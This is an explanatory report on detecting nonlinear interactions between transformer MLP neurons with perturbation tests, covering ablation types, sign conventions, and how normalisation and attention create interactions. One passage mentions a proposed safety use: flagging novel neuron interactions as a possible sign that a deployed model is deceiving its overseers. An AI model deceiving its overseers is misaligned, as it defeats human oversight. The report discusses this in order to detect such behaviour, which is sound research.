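# Detecting nonlinear interactions between neurons in transformers by perturbation testing

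## Neurons, perturbations and the definition of an interaction

A transformer is a neural network that takes a text and predicts what comes next. Most current large language models are transformers. Even a small one contains tens of thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number at each point in the text. Perturbation testing means changing some of those numbers while the model runs and measuring how the prediction changes. Two neurons interact when the effect of changing both at once differs from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

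*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This shows that the group matters, but not whether each neuron contributes its own share or some matter only in combination.

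### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer reads the current vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

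Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its attention heads assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The MLP block contains the neurons and processes each position separately.

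Modern models also normalise the vector before passing it to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend on the whole vector, so one neuron's contribution to the stream slightly rescales everything else in the input to later blocks.

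An MLP neuron has three parts:

- Its *input weights* are a list of numbers, one for each entry of the residual stream. The neuron multiplies each entry by its weight and sums the products, which gives a high total when the stream matches a particular pattern.
- Its *activation* is the number that comes out when this total passes through a nonlinear function.
- Its *output direction* is a fixed vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

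The block's output is the sum of these contributions. Each neuron's activation changes from prompt to prompt, while its output direction stays the same.

Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the activation of the common SwiGLU type as Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where x_gate and x_in are the weighted totals from the two sets. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones, so x_gate largely determines how strongly x_in affects the activation. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses the similar GeGLU. In these models, Yavuz treats the full product, which multiplies the output direction, as the neuron's activation.

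In this report, "neuron" always means a hidden unit of an MLP block. Some of the literature uses the word more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component's output, such as one of the 768 outputs of a layer in the model BERT. Much of the relevant evidence comes from larger or different units (attention heads, whole layers, features that a second network has learned to extract), and a result about heads may not hold for neurons.

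### Perturbation and loss

A perturbation is any deliberate change to a neuron's activation during a run of the model. An ablation replaces the activation with zero, the neuron's mean, or its value on another prompt. A shift adds some amount to the activation, so the neuron still responds to its inputs. Since a neuron has a separate activation at every token position, the experimenter also has to choose which positions to perturb. Yavuz perturbs neurons only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer.

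The output measure, Y, is a numerical score for a run. In the *Lion King* case, Yavuz uses a logit difference, the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Other choices are the log-probability of the right answer and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the unperturbed run. KL divergence increases as a perturbation does more damage, so it enters the formulas below with a minus sign.

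The loss D(S) is Y in the unperturbed run minus Y when the neurons in the set S are perturbed. It is unrelated to the training loss. D(S) is positive if the perturbation weakened the behaviour under study and negative if it strengthened it.

### The pairwise interaction

For two neurons i and j, the pairwise interaction is

I(i,j) = D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j)

where D(i,j) is the loss from perturbing both. Writing each loss out in terms of Y gives

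I(i,j) = Y(i perturbed) + Y(j perturbed) − Y(both perturbed) − Y(neither perturbed)

which makes the cost plain: four runs of the model on the same prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the unperturbed run, 3.0 with i ablated, 3.5 with j ablated and 1.0 with both ablated. The single losses are 1.0 and 0.5, so simple addition predicts a joint loss of 1.5. The actual joint loss is 3.0, and I = +1.5.

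If Y were a linear function of the two activations, the interaction I would be zero for every pair, because each neuron would contribute a fixed amount per unit of activation regardless of the other's activation. An interaction therefore requires a nonlinear component between the neurons and the output, such as a normalisation step, an attention head or a later neuron.

Logic gates give the clearest examples. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the connections inside a model as a mixture of AND gates (the output needs both inputs), OR gates (either input is enough) and ADDER gates (the inputs sum). These gates join components such as attention heads and MLPs, but the arithmetic is the same for neurons. Suppose two neurons feed into a gate with output Y. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), both are on in the unperturbed run,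 and ablating a neuron switches it off.

| Gate | Y, both on | Y, i off | Y, j off | Y, both off | D(i) | D(j) | D(i,j) | I(i,j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the AND gate, switching off either neuron removes the whole output, so switching off the second has no further effect. Adding the single losses counts the same loss twice, and I is −1. With the OR gate, either neuron alone can produce the output. Switching off one therefore has no effect, but switching off both removes the whole output, and I is +1.

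Real activations are continuous, but they can interact in similar ways. For example, the product of two activations acts as a soft version of AND. If Y is this product, setting either activation or both to zero removes the whole product, so I equals minus the product.

The interactions in both gates depend on both inputs being on. On a prompt where only i is on, ablating i lowers the OR gate's output by 1, ablating j lowers it by 0 and ablating both lowers it by 1, so I is zero. The AND gate's output is already zero on this prompt and no ablation changes it, so I is zero again. A value of I therefore describes a pair of neurons on a particular prompt, or on average over a particular set of prompts, and the same pair can interact strongly on one prompt and not at all on another.

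### Why it matters whether effects add

A natural way to find important neurons is to ablate them one at a time and rank them by the resulting loss. Sajjad and colleagues describe this as an established use of ablation, and note that finding groups of neurons that work together would in principle require ablating every possible combination, which is computationally intractable. So people use single-neuron effects instead. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), a method for finding the MLP neurons behind particular behaviours of chat models, sums single-neuron scores as a first approximation and checks that approximation on some pairs. If losses add, these scores are enough to predict the effect of ablating any group. If they don't, the ranking can understate or overstate a neuron's importance. The two neurons of an OR pair each score zero and fall to the bottom of the ranking, although ablating both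 makes the behaviour fail. The two neurons of an AND pair each get full credit for the same output.

Something like the OR case happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, though with attention heads rather than neurons. Given a sentence about Mary and John, three heads help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. A backup is a component whose effect grows when another component doing similar work is removed. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

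MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris write in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" They also suggest a safety use. If parts of a deployed model began to interact in a way that never occurred on the data its developers had supervised closely, that would be a qualitatively new kind of behaviour, and perhaps a warning sign that the model was deceiving its overseers. They propose this as future work, without experimental evidence. Additivity might still be a very good assumption for most pairs of neurons, but we would have to measure interactions to find out.

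### Signs and labels

Papers on this subject use different sign conventions. Yavuz, *Perturbation Probing*, and Gong and colleagues all subtract the single effects from the joint effect, as above. Gong and colleagues apply the formula to the whole vector of logits, so they get a vector of interactions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four runs with every sign reversed.

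Every sign in the table reverses if interactions are measured by what a component adds when it is present, as is customary in game theory, instead of what is lost when it is removed. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008), which is about decisions with several criteria, calls an interaction positive when two criteria together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, and negative when one can substitute for the other. Each input of an AND gate is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1, so the interaction is +1. Each input of an OR gate is worth 1 alone and the two together are also worth 1, so the interaction is −1.

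The labels "synergy" and "redundancy" are worse, because they do not follow the sign consistently. Aghilar and colleagues define synergy so that an AND pair is synergistic and an OR pair is redundant. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, also call positive values synergy and negative values redundancy, but they compute them from removals, so an AND pair comes out as redundant. Gong and colleagues also use removals, but they identify backups where the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses, which Shreyas and colleagues would call synergy.

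This can lead to mistaken conclusions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated learned features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-expression data, and found that joint effects were almost always smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and concludes that the model contains no gates that need several of the tested features at once. But an AND gate with its inputs on gives the same result, because removing either input already turns the gate off. "Redundancy" here means that the damage from the ablations overlaps, and it overlaps completely when two components are both indispensable to one computation, even though neither can do the other's job.

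Throughout this report, I is the joint loss minus the two single losses, and results from other conventions are converted to match. The loss is superadditive when I is positive, meaning that the loss from perturbing both neurons is greater than the sum of the two single losses, and subadditive when I is negative. "Synergy" and "redundancy" appear only when reporting an author's own wording.

Even these neutral terms become hard to read when a neuron suppresses the behaviour that Y measures. If either of two neurons is enough to suppress the right answer, Y is 0 while at least one is on and 1 when both are off. The single losses are then 0 and 0, the joint loss is −1, and I = −1, the same value as for the AND gate, even though the two neurons are perfect substitutes. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. With both on, Y is 0; ablating either input raises Y to 1, and ablating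 both returns it to 0. The single losses are −1 and −1, the joint loss is 0, and I = +2, which is called a "superadditive loss" even though perturbing both neurons does not reduce Y.

A component can also be harmful, so that removing it improves the score. Shreyas and colleagues ablated attention heads and a selected set of MLP neurons in AlphaMed-7B, a medical language model, first separately and then together. The effects were −0.216 for the heads, +1.829 for the neurons and +1.385 for both, so I = −0.228, which is redundancy under their definition. If a positive effect means a drop in the score, as it does elsewhere in the paper, removing the heads improved the score by 0.216 with the neurons intact and by 0.444 with them ablated. It is odd to describe that as overlapping contributions. This is a single unreplicated measurement, which Shreyas and colleagues decline to interpret, but it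 illustrates why a value of I should be reported with the three losses used to compute it.

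## Where interactions between neurons come from in a transformer

Take two neurons, i and j, in the same MLP block and at the same token position. Both read the same residual stream and neither receives the other's output, so ablating i leaves j's activation exactly as it was. The block then adds the two outputs together. Nothing so far can make the joint loss differ from the sum of the single losses. If the pair interacts, the cause must lie later in the model: in a normalisation step, in the attention scores of a later layer, in the activation function of a later neuron, or in the final softmax if Y is a probability rather than a logit. *Perturbation Probing* stops halfway through this argument and concludes that same-layer effects add exactly, which overlooks the rest of the model. (In some models, such as Gemma 2, "later" begins inside the block, because they normalise the block's output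 before adding it to the stream.)

### A formula for two neurons in the same layer

Let z be the residual stream just after the block, and let Ψ be the function that the rest of the model computes from it, so that Y = Ψ(z). Perturbing neuron i changes its activation by some amount Δa_i, which moves the stream by Δa_i w_i, where w_i is the neuron's output direction. Perturbing j moves the stream by Δa_j w_j. Since neither perturbation affects the other neuron, perturbing both moves the stream by the sum of the two. The four runs of a pairwise test therefore evaluate Ψ at the four corners of a parallelogram:

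I(i,j) = Ψ(z + Δa_i w_i) + Ψ(z + Δa_j w_j) − Ψ(z + Δa_i w_i + Δa_j w_j) − Ψ(z)

Regrouping the terms gives the change in Y from perturbing i while j is intact, minus the change in Y from perturbing i while j is perturbed. So I measures how much j's state alters the effect of perturbing i.

The effect of a small step along w_i is a first derivative of Ψ. The rate at which that effect changes as the stream moves along w_j is a second derivative. Adding up these second derivatives over the whole parallelogram gives

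I(i,j) = −Δa_i Δa_j w_iᵀ H̄ w_j

Here H is the Hessian, the grid of all second derivatives of Ψ, and H̄ is its average over the parallelogram. The product w_iᵀ H̄ w_j is the average curvature of Y in the two neurons' directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves an identity of this form for one component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) and everything that bypasses it, and the same steps work for two neurons. The formula is exact as long as Ψ has continuous second derivatives. The paper shows that softmax, GELU, SwiGLU, LayerNorm and RMSNorm all meet this condition, so the formula applies to most current models.

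If we zero-ablate two neurons with positive activations, both Δa's are negative and their product is positive, so the minus sign gives I the opposite sign to the curvature. Neurons that make each other more effective, like the inputs of an AND gate, therefore have positive curvature and a negative I.

The interaction is zero in three situations:

- One of the perturbations does nothing, because the neuron already had the value that the ablation would give it.
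- The effects of the two neurons simply add on the way to the output. This happens if Ψ is linear (plus a constant) over the parallelogram, but also if Ψ is highly nonlinear and the two neurons feed separate parts of it.
- Positive and negative curvature cancel, either across the parallelogram or between different downstream components.

Two neurons that write to the residual stream in perpendicular directions can still interact if a later component combines their outputs nonlinearly.

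### Normalisation

Suppose the residual stream has two entries. Neurons i and j each add (2, 0) to it, and the rest of the model adds (0, 3). A normalisation step then divides the stream by its length, and Y is the first entry of the result.

| Run | Stream | Length | Y | Y with length held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ablated | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Either one ablated | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 0.555 | 0.400 |
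| Both ablated | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each single loss is 0.245 and the joint loss is 0.8, so I = 0.8 − 0.245 − 0.245 ≈ +0.31. Each neuron still writes (2, 0) when the other is ablated, so neither compensates for the other, though in an experiment they would look like a pair of backups. The interaction arises because ablating one neuron shortens the stream, so the other's 2 is divided by 3.606 instead of 5. With the length held at 5, each single loss is 0.4 and the interaction vanishes.

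Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for this effect in real models. If S is the normalisation scale before an ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where the direct effect is the amount that a component itself writes towards the logit, at the old scale. In the example S/S′ is 1.387, so the first term is +0.309 and the second is −0.555, which sum to −0.245, the single loss with its sign reversed. The first term is the repair: ablating one thing amplifies everything that remains.

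They measured attention heads rather than neurons. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, they examined the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Ablating the head reduced the normalisation scale on 100% of these tokens when they replaced its output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its mean output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on unrelated text. Averaged over many layers in several models, LayerNorm compensated for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. They call this number directional, because they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Since the rescaling acts on the whole residual stream, it should create at least a small interaction between almost any two units that write towards the same logit.

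Normalisation can also give I the opposite sign. Let the background be (4, 1), and let i and j write the perpendicular vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). Then Y is 0.894 with both neurons on, 0.800 without i, 0.986 without j and 0.970 without either, so I is about −0.08.

Normalisation may not be the main source of nonlinearity in a transformer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm and then tested attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, so nonlinearity makes it less accurate. In GPT-2 small, the estimate was no more accurate without LayerNorm than in a normal model with comparable fine-tuning, which suggests that other nonlinearities caused most of the error. This evidence is limited because the test replaced the residual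 stream in front of each layer rather than individual neurons, and because a model that has learned to work without LayerNorm may have become more nonlinear elsewhere.

### Later neurons

A later neuron with a threshold can combine two additive inputs like an AND gate. Suppose i and j both have activation 1, and a later neuron receives their sum and outputs the amount by which it exceeds 1. With both inputs on, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Ablating either input, or both, reduces the output to 0. If Y is this output, all three losses are 1 and I = −1.

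If the later neuron's output direction is reversed, so that it lowers the measured logit instead of raising it, every loss changes sign and I becomes +1, although i and j still both have to be on before the later neuron does anything. A later neuron's contribution to I is minus the product of the two activation changes, how strongly i and j each drive the neuron, how strongly the neuron drives Y, and the average curvature of its activation function. Changing the sign of any one of these factors therefore changes the sign of the contribution.

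The threshold example also shows that second derivatives taken at the unperturbed point can miss an interaction when used as a screening score. The activation function here is a straight line on either side of a kink, so its second derivative is zero at the unperturbed point and almost everywhere else. The interaction comes entirely from the kink, which lies between the unperturbed run and the ablated ones. Real activation functions such as GELU are smooth, but they still bend mostly within a narrow range, so the same problem can arise.

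Gated neurons can create interactions without a threshold, because they multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream. If neuron i feeds only the gate of a later neuron and neuron j feeds only its other input, the later neuron's activation is a product in which i affects one factor and j affects the other. When the gate is well above zero, the activation is close to the plain product of the two sums, which is close to a soft AND.

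### Attention

Attention involves two multiplications. In the first, a head computes an attention score as the product of a query, which comes from the position that receives information, and a key, which comes from the position that supplies it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* attributes high scores to matching features in the query and key. A neuron that writes to the query and one that writes to the key can therefore interact even though they act at different token positions.

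*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, which multiply to a score of 180. The score falls by 180 whether the query, the key or both are set to zero, so I = −180. The example shows that a gradient estimate for the shared input is 360, twice the true drop, because it counts the product once through each factor.

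The second multiplication comes after the softmax has turned the attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Each weight multiplies a value vector, which carries information from the position being attended to. A neuron that changes a weight therefore interacts with a neuron that changes the value vector which that weight multiplies.

The softmax also produces interactions of the opposite sign. Edin and colleagues consider a head that attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. Removing the first score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so I = +1, as with an OR gate. This happens because the weights have to sum to 1, so the weight removed from one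 position moves to the others, even though no component has learned to act as a backup.

To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues searched seven language models for heads whose strongly weighted positions made nearly equal contributions to the output. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. On a fact-checking task in Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently caused a greater loss than the two separate removals combined. They had selected these cases because the theory predicts a positive interaction there, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is among attention scores in general. The test also removed scores rather than neurons, and a neuron would take part in the interaction only to the extent that its output changes one of these scores.

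According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, all influence between features at different positions passes through attention, so any interaction between two neurons at different positions involves it. The nonlinearity can still arise elsewhere. A head with fixed attention weights can carry both neurons' outputs to a third position, where a normalisation step or a later neuron combines them nonlinearly.

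### Neurons in different layers

If j is in a later layer than i, ablating i may change j's activation, and the argument above no longer applies. For example, in a linear network where a_j = k a_i and Y = c a_j + d a_i, neuron i affects the output both directly and through j. Let k = 2, c = 3, d = 1 and a_i = 1.

| Run | a_i | a_j | Y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 1 | 2 | 7 | |
| Set i to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
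| Set j to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The interaction is 7 − 7 − 6 = −6, which is −ck, even though the network has no nonlinearity. The sum of the single losses includes the path from i through j twice, once because ablating i removes the signal at its source and once because ablating j blocks it further along.

Shifting the neurons instead of setting them to zero gives I = 0. Adding −1 to i lowers both a_i and a_j to 0, for a loss of 7, and adding −2 to j alone lowers a_j to 0, for a loss of 6. These single losses are the same as before. With both shifts, however, the change in i lowers a_j to 0 and the shift in j lowers it further to −2, so Y is −6 and the joint loss is 13, the sum of the single losses. The results differ because setting a neuron to zero disconnects it from its inputs, while a shift leaves the connection in place. An ablation contrast across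 layers therefore does not by itself show nonlinearity, but a nonzero I measured with shifts does require some nonlinearity after j.

The ablation value for the general case splits into two parts, and it takes one extra run to separate them. In that run, ablate i but hold j at the activation it had in the unperturbed run. Then

I = [Y(i ablated, j free) − Y(i ablated, j held)] + curvature term

The bracket is the chain term, which is the part of i's effect that passes through j, measured with i ablated. The curvature term is −Δa_i Δa_j times the average mixed second derivative of Y, with j treated as an independent input instead of a function of i. In the linear example, the extra run has a_i = 0 and a_j = 2, so Y = 6. The chain term is therefore 0 − 6 = −6, and the curvature term is zero.

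The chain term doesn't depend on j's replacement value. We could "ablate" j by fixing it at the activation it already has, which adds no loss on its own. The joint loss would then be 1, the single losses 7 and 0, and I would still be −6. An ablation that changes nothing guarantees a zero interaction for a same-layer pair, but not across layers, because fixing the later neuron also stops it from responding when the earlier one is ablated.

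The chain term can also be positive. Rushing and Nanda describe erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, which depends on it, adds −0.7x. Zero-ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the cancellation disappears too. Ablating the later component raises the logit by 0.7x, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3x, so I = +0.7x. A backup would also make I positive, but here neither component could do the other's job, and a linear network can produce the same result.

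Individual neurons can compensate for an ablated attention head. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads and measured how neurons in the final MLP block responded. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been suppressing the correct token, and suppressed it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron of the 11,008 in that block offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The top neuron varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

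There is also evidence of chains with a negative I. In the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, some early heads detect a repeated name, and later heads use that information to make the model less likely to predict it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these heads in pairs, one early and one late, by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without a repeated name. All 36 pairs had a negative interaction in the logit difference, from −0.004 to −0.503. The researchers interpret this as serial dependency, which seems right. But a linear chain would also give negative interactions, so these results don't show how nonlinear the dependency is.

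Vaidyanathan and colleagues found more mixed interactions between whole MLP blocks, on prompts where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. The earliest block, MLP0, had interactions of −0.29 to −0.39 with each of the next three, as one would expect from a chain. But MLP1 and MLP2 had an interaction of +0.22. Replacing their outputs with means lowered performance by 0.374 and 0.517 separately and by 1.107 together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two blocks' functions overlap. In the linear example, a positive interaction is consistent with a negative k, meaning that MLP1's output normally reduces the useful part of MLP2's.

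### How large the curvature term can get

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive an upper bound. Their interaction is between one component and everything that bypasses it when the prompt changes, and it has the opposite sign to I. The size of the interaction is at most the distance that the component's output moves, times the distance that the bypass moves, times the largest curvature of Ψ anywhere on the parallelogram. For two neurons in the same layer, the same argument gives

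|I(i,j)| ≤ |Δa_i| ‖w_i‖ |Δa_j| ‖w_j‖ max‖H‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of an output direction and ‖H‖ is the largest second derivative in any direction.

Halving both perturbations cuts this bound to a quarter or less, while the single losses usually fall only to about half. Small perturbations therefore make neurons look more additive than large ones do. If only one perturbation changes, the bound changes in proportion to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in GPT-2. When they gradually moved each of six heads from its original output to a substituted one, the interaction grew approximately linearly with the distance. The bound is less useful for ruling out particular pairs, because it assumes the worst direction at the worst point, and finding that point in a large model would take far more compute than running the pairwise test.

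Interactions can be small or zero even when a transformer has nonlinear components. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into working transformers, which researchers use as test cases because they know exactly how each one works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between components and their bypasses in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero for nearly half of the combinations of component and prompt pair where replacing the component changed the output.

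Transformers compiled by Tracr have the usual attention and MLP blocks, but every variable has a separate set of directions in the stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and an operation takes its input only from the variables that its part of the program mentions. An interaction can therefore appear only where one operation uses two variables that both change, such as when it compares two counts. In an ordinary transformer, every normalisation step reads the whole stream. A method that assumes additivity could therefore do very well on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

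### Locating the source by freezing

We can find out which part of the model produces an interaction by recording a quantity in the unperturbed run, holding it at that value in all four runs of the pairwise test, and computing I again. We did this in the normalisation example when we held the length at 5.

- *Normalisation scales.* Keep the divisor from the unperturbed run. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations inside an image-generating transformer, freezes only the divisor in LayerNorm and continues to recompute the subtraction of the average, because the subtraction is linear and cannot create an interaction.
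- *Attention patterns.* Keep the attention weights and let the value vectors change. The head then becomes a fixed linear map from its inputs to its output, and any interaction through queries, keys or the attention softmax disappears.
- *Later activations.* Keep the activation of a later neuron, or of a whole MLP block. This removes everything that the pair does through that neuron, including its linear effects. To remove only the curvature, replace the activation function with a straight line that has its slope at the unperturbed point.

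Rushing and Nanda used a comparison of this kind to identify LayerNorm as a cause of self-repair. They ablated a head with all later components frozen, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen too, and the logit differed significantly between the two runs. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread freezes both attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders (networks trained to imitate an MLP block using more interpretable features). Direct effects between features are then linear for a given prompt. This makes the effects much easier to trace, but removes several of the sources of interaction that one would want to study.

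Edin and colleagues also freeze normalisation, but only while they compute gradients. The model itself runs as usual, so the procedure improves an estimate of importance but does not test where an interaction comes from.

If Y is a logit difference, freezing every scale, attention pattern and later activation should bring I to zero for a same-layer pair, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug. For a cross-layer pair under ablation, the experimenter also has to hold j fixed in the run that ablates only i, or the chain term remains.

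Interpreting a partial freeze is harder because successive nonlinearities don't contribute separate amounts. In the normalisation example, suppose the result (the first entry divided by the length) is passed to a later neuron whose output, Y, is any excess over 0.5.

| Frozen part | D(i) = D(j) | D(i,j) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.300 | −0.191 |
| Length | 0.300 | 0.300 | −0.300 |
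| Slope of the later neuron | 0.245 | 0.800 | +0.309 |
| Length and slope | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0 |

Freezing the length lowers I by 0.109, so normalisation seems to contribute +0.109. Freezing the slope raises I by 0.500, so the threshold seems to contribute −0.500. These add up to −0.391, about twice the actual interaction of −0.191. The threshold is clearly why I is negative, but there is no unique way to divide −0.191 between the two sources. An experiment that froze only one of them would be misleading about the other.

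## How the choice of perturbation and output measure affects the result

Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero at the last token lowered the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a logit difference, by 27%. Replacing their activations with their means, or with their values on a different capital question, changed it by about 0%. The activations hardly vary between questions, with a typical deviation from the mean of 0.12 and a typical size of 2.53. Setting the neurons to zero therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed information specific to Paris.

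The size of the perturbation, the output measure, the token positions and the set of prompts can matter just as much, and most of them can change an interaction's sign as well as its size.

### What to put in place of the activation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's activation into its average over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

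The choice of perturbation affects interactions even more than single losses, because an interaction between two neurons in the same layer scales with the product of their activation changes. The activation of a typical neuron in Yavuz's group changes about 21 times as much under zero ablation as under mean ablation. If the slope and curvature of Y stayed the same over that range, each single loss would be about 21 times as large under zero ablation, and the interaction about 440 times as large.

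| Perturbation | What the loss measures | Extra cost | Distance from normal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The effect of everything the neuron writes, including any constant part | None | Large if the neuron is rarely near zero |
| Mean ablation | The effect of this prompt's deviation from the average | One pass over a set of reference prompts | Usually small, but the neuron may never take its mean value |
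| Resample ablation | The effect of swapping in another prompt's value | One run per replacement prompt, and several of them to average over | The value is normal, but may not fit the rest of the prompt |
| Optimal ablation | The least damage possible if the neuron carries no information about the prompt | A search for the best constant | Small, judged by the effect on the output |
| Small shift | Sensitivity close to the unperturbed state | None | Very small |
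| Full sweep | How the effect changes over the neuron's whole range | k runs for one neuron and k² for a pair, with k values each | Whatever the range includes |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model. The mean can also be an unusual value for a unit. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a unit in RoBERTa whose activations cluster around two nonzero values. Its mean could easily lie between the clusters, where its activations rarely fall. The paper proposes "peak ablation", which uses the most common value instead.

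In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradicts the information from other components. Their optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises the average damage over a set of prompts. A constant carries no information about the current prompt, so it deletes all the information that the original value carried about it. Any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

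Spoofing alone can create an interaction. Suppose neurons i and j both encode the name in a prompt. Replacing only i with its value from another prompt gives the model two conflicting names, while replacing both with their values from that prompt gives it one consistent wrong name. The conflict adds to the single losses but not to the joint loss, which lowers I. Taking the two values from two different prompts would put a conflict in the joint run as well. A report of a resampling experiment should therefore state whether both values came from the same prompt.

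With optimal ablation, the best constant for neuron i may change once j is also ablated. If we search again for the joint run, the replacement values are no longer the same in every run, and the interaction I can be nonzero even in a linear model. Searching again can only reduce the joint damage that the search minimises, so it biases I downwards on that measure. It is better to find each neuron's constant once and use it in every run. A neuron's constant is one number, so a coarse sweep would find it, whereas an attention head's constant is a vector. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean.

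### How much the ablation types disagree

Li and Janson compared ablation types on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks one at a time and measured how far the predictions moved from the full model's. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They argue that at least 89% of the damage from zero-ablating that component was therefore spoofing. They also replaced each activation with its value on a matched prompt that differed only in the names. This damage was close to the minimum, with optimal ablation doing 88.9% as much. The ranking of components under matched replacement correlated at 0.907 with the ranking under optimal ablation, but only at 0.590 with the ranking under zero ablation.

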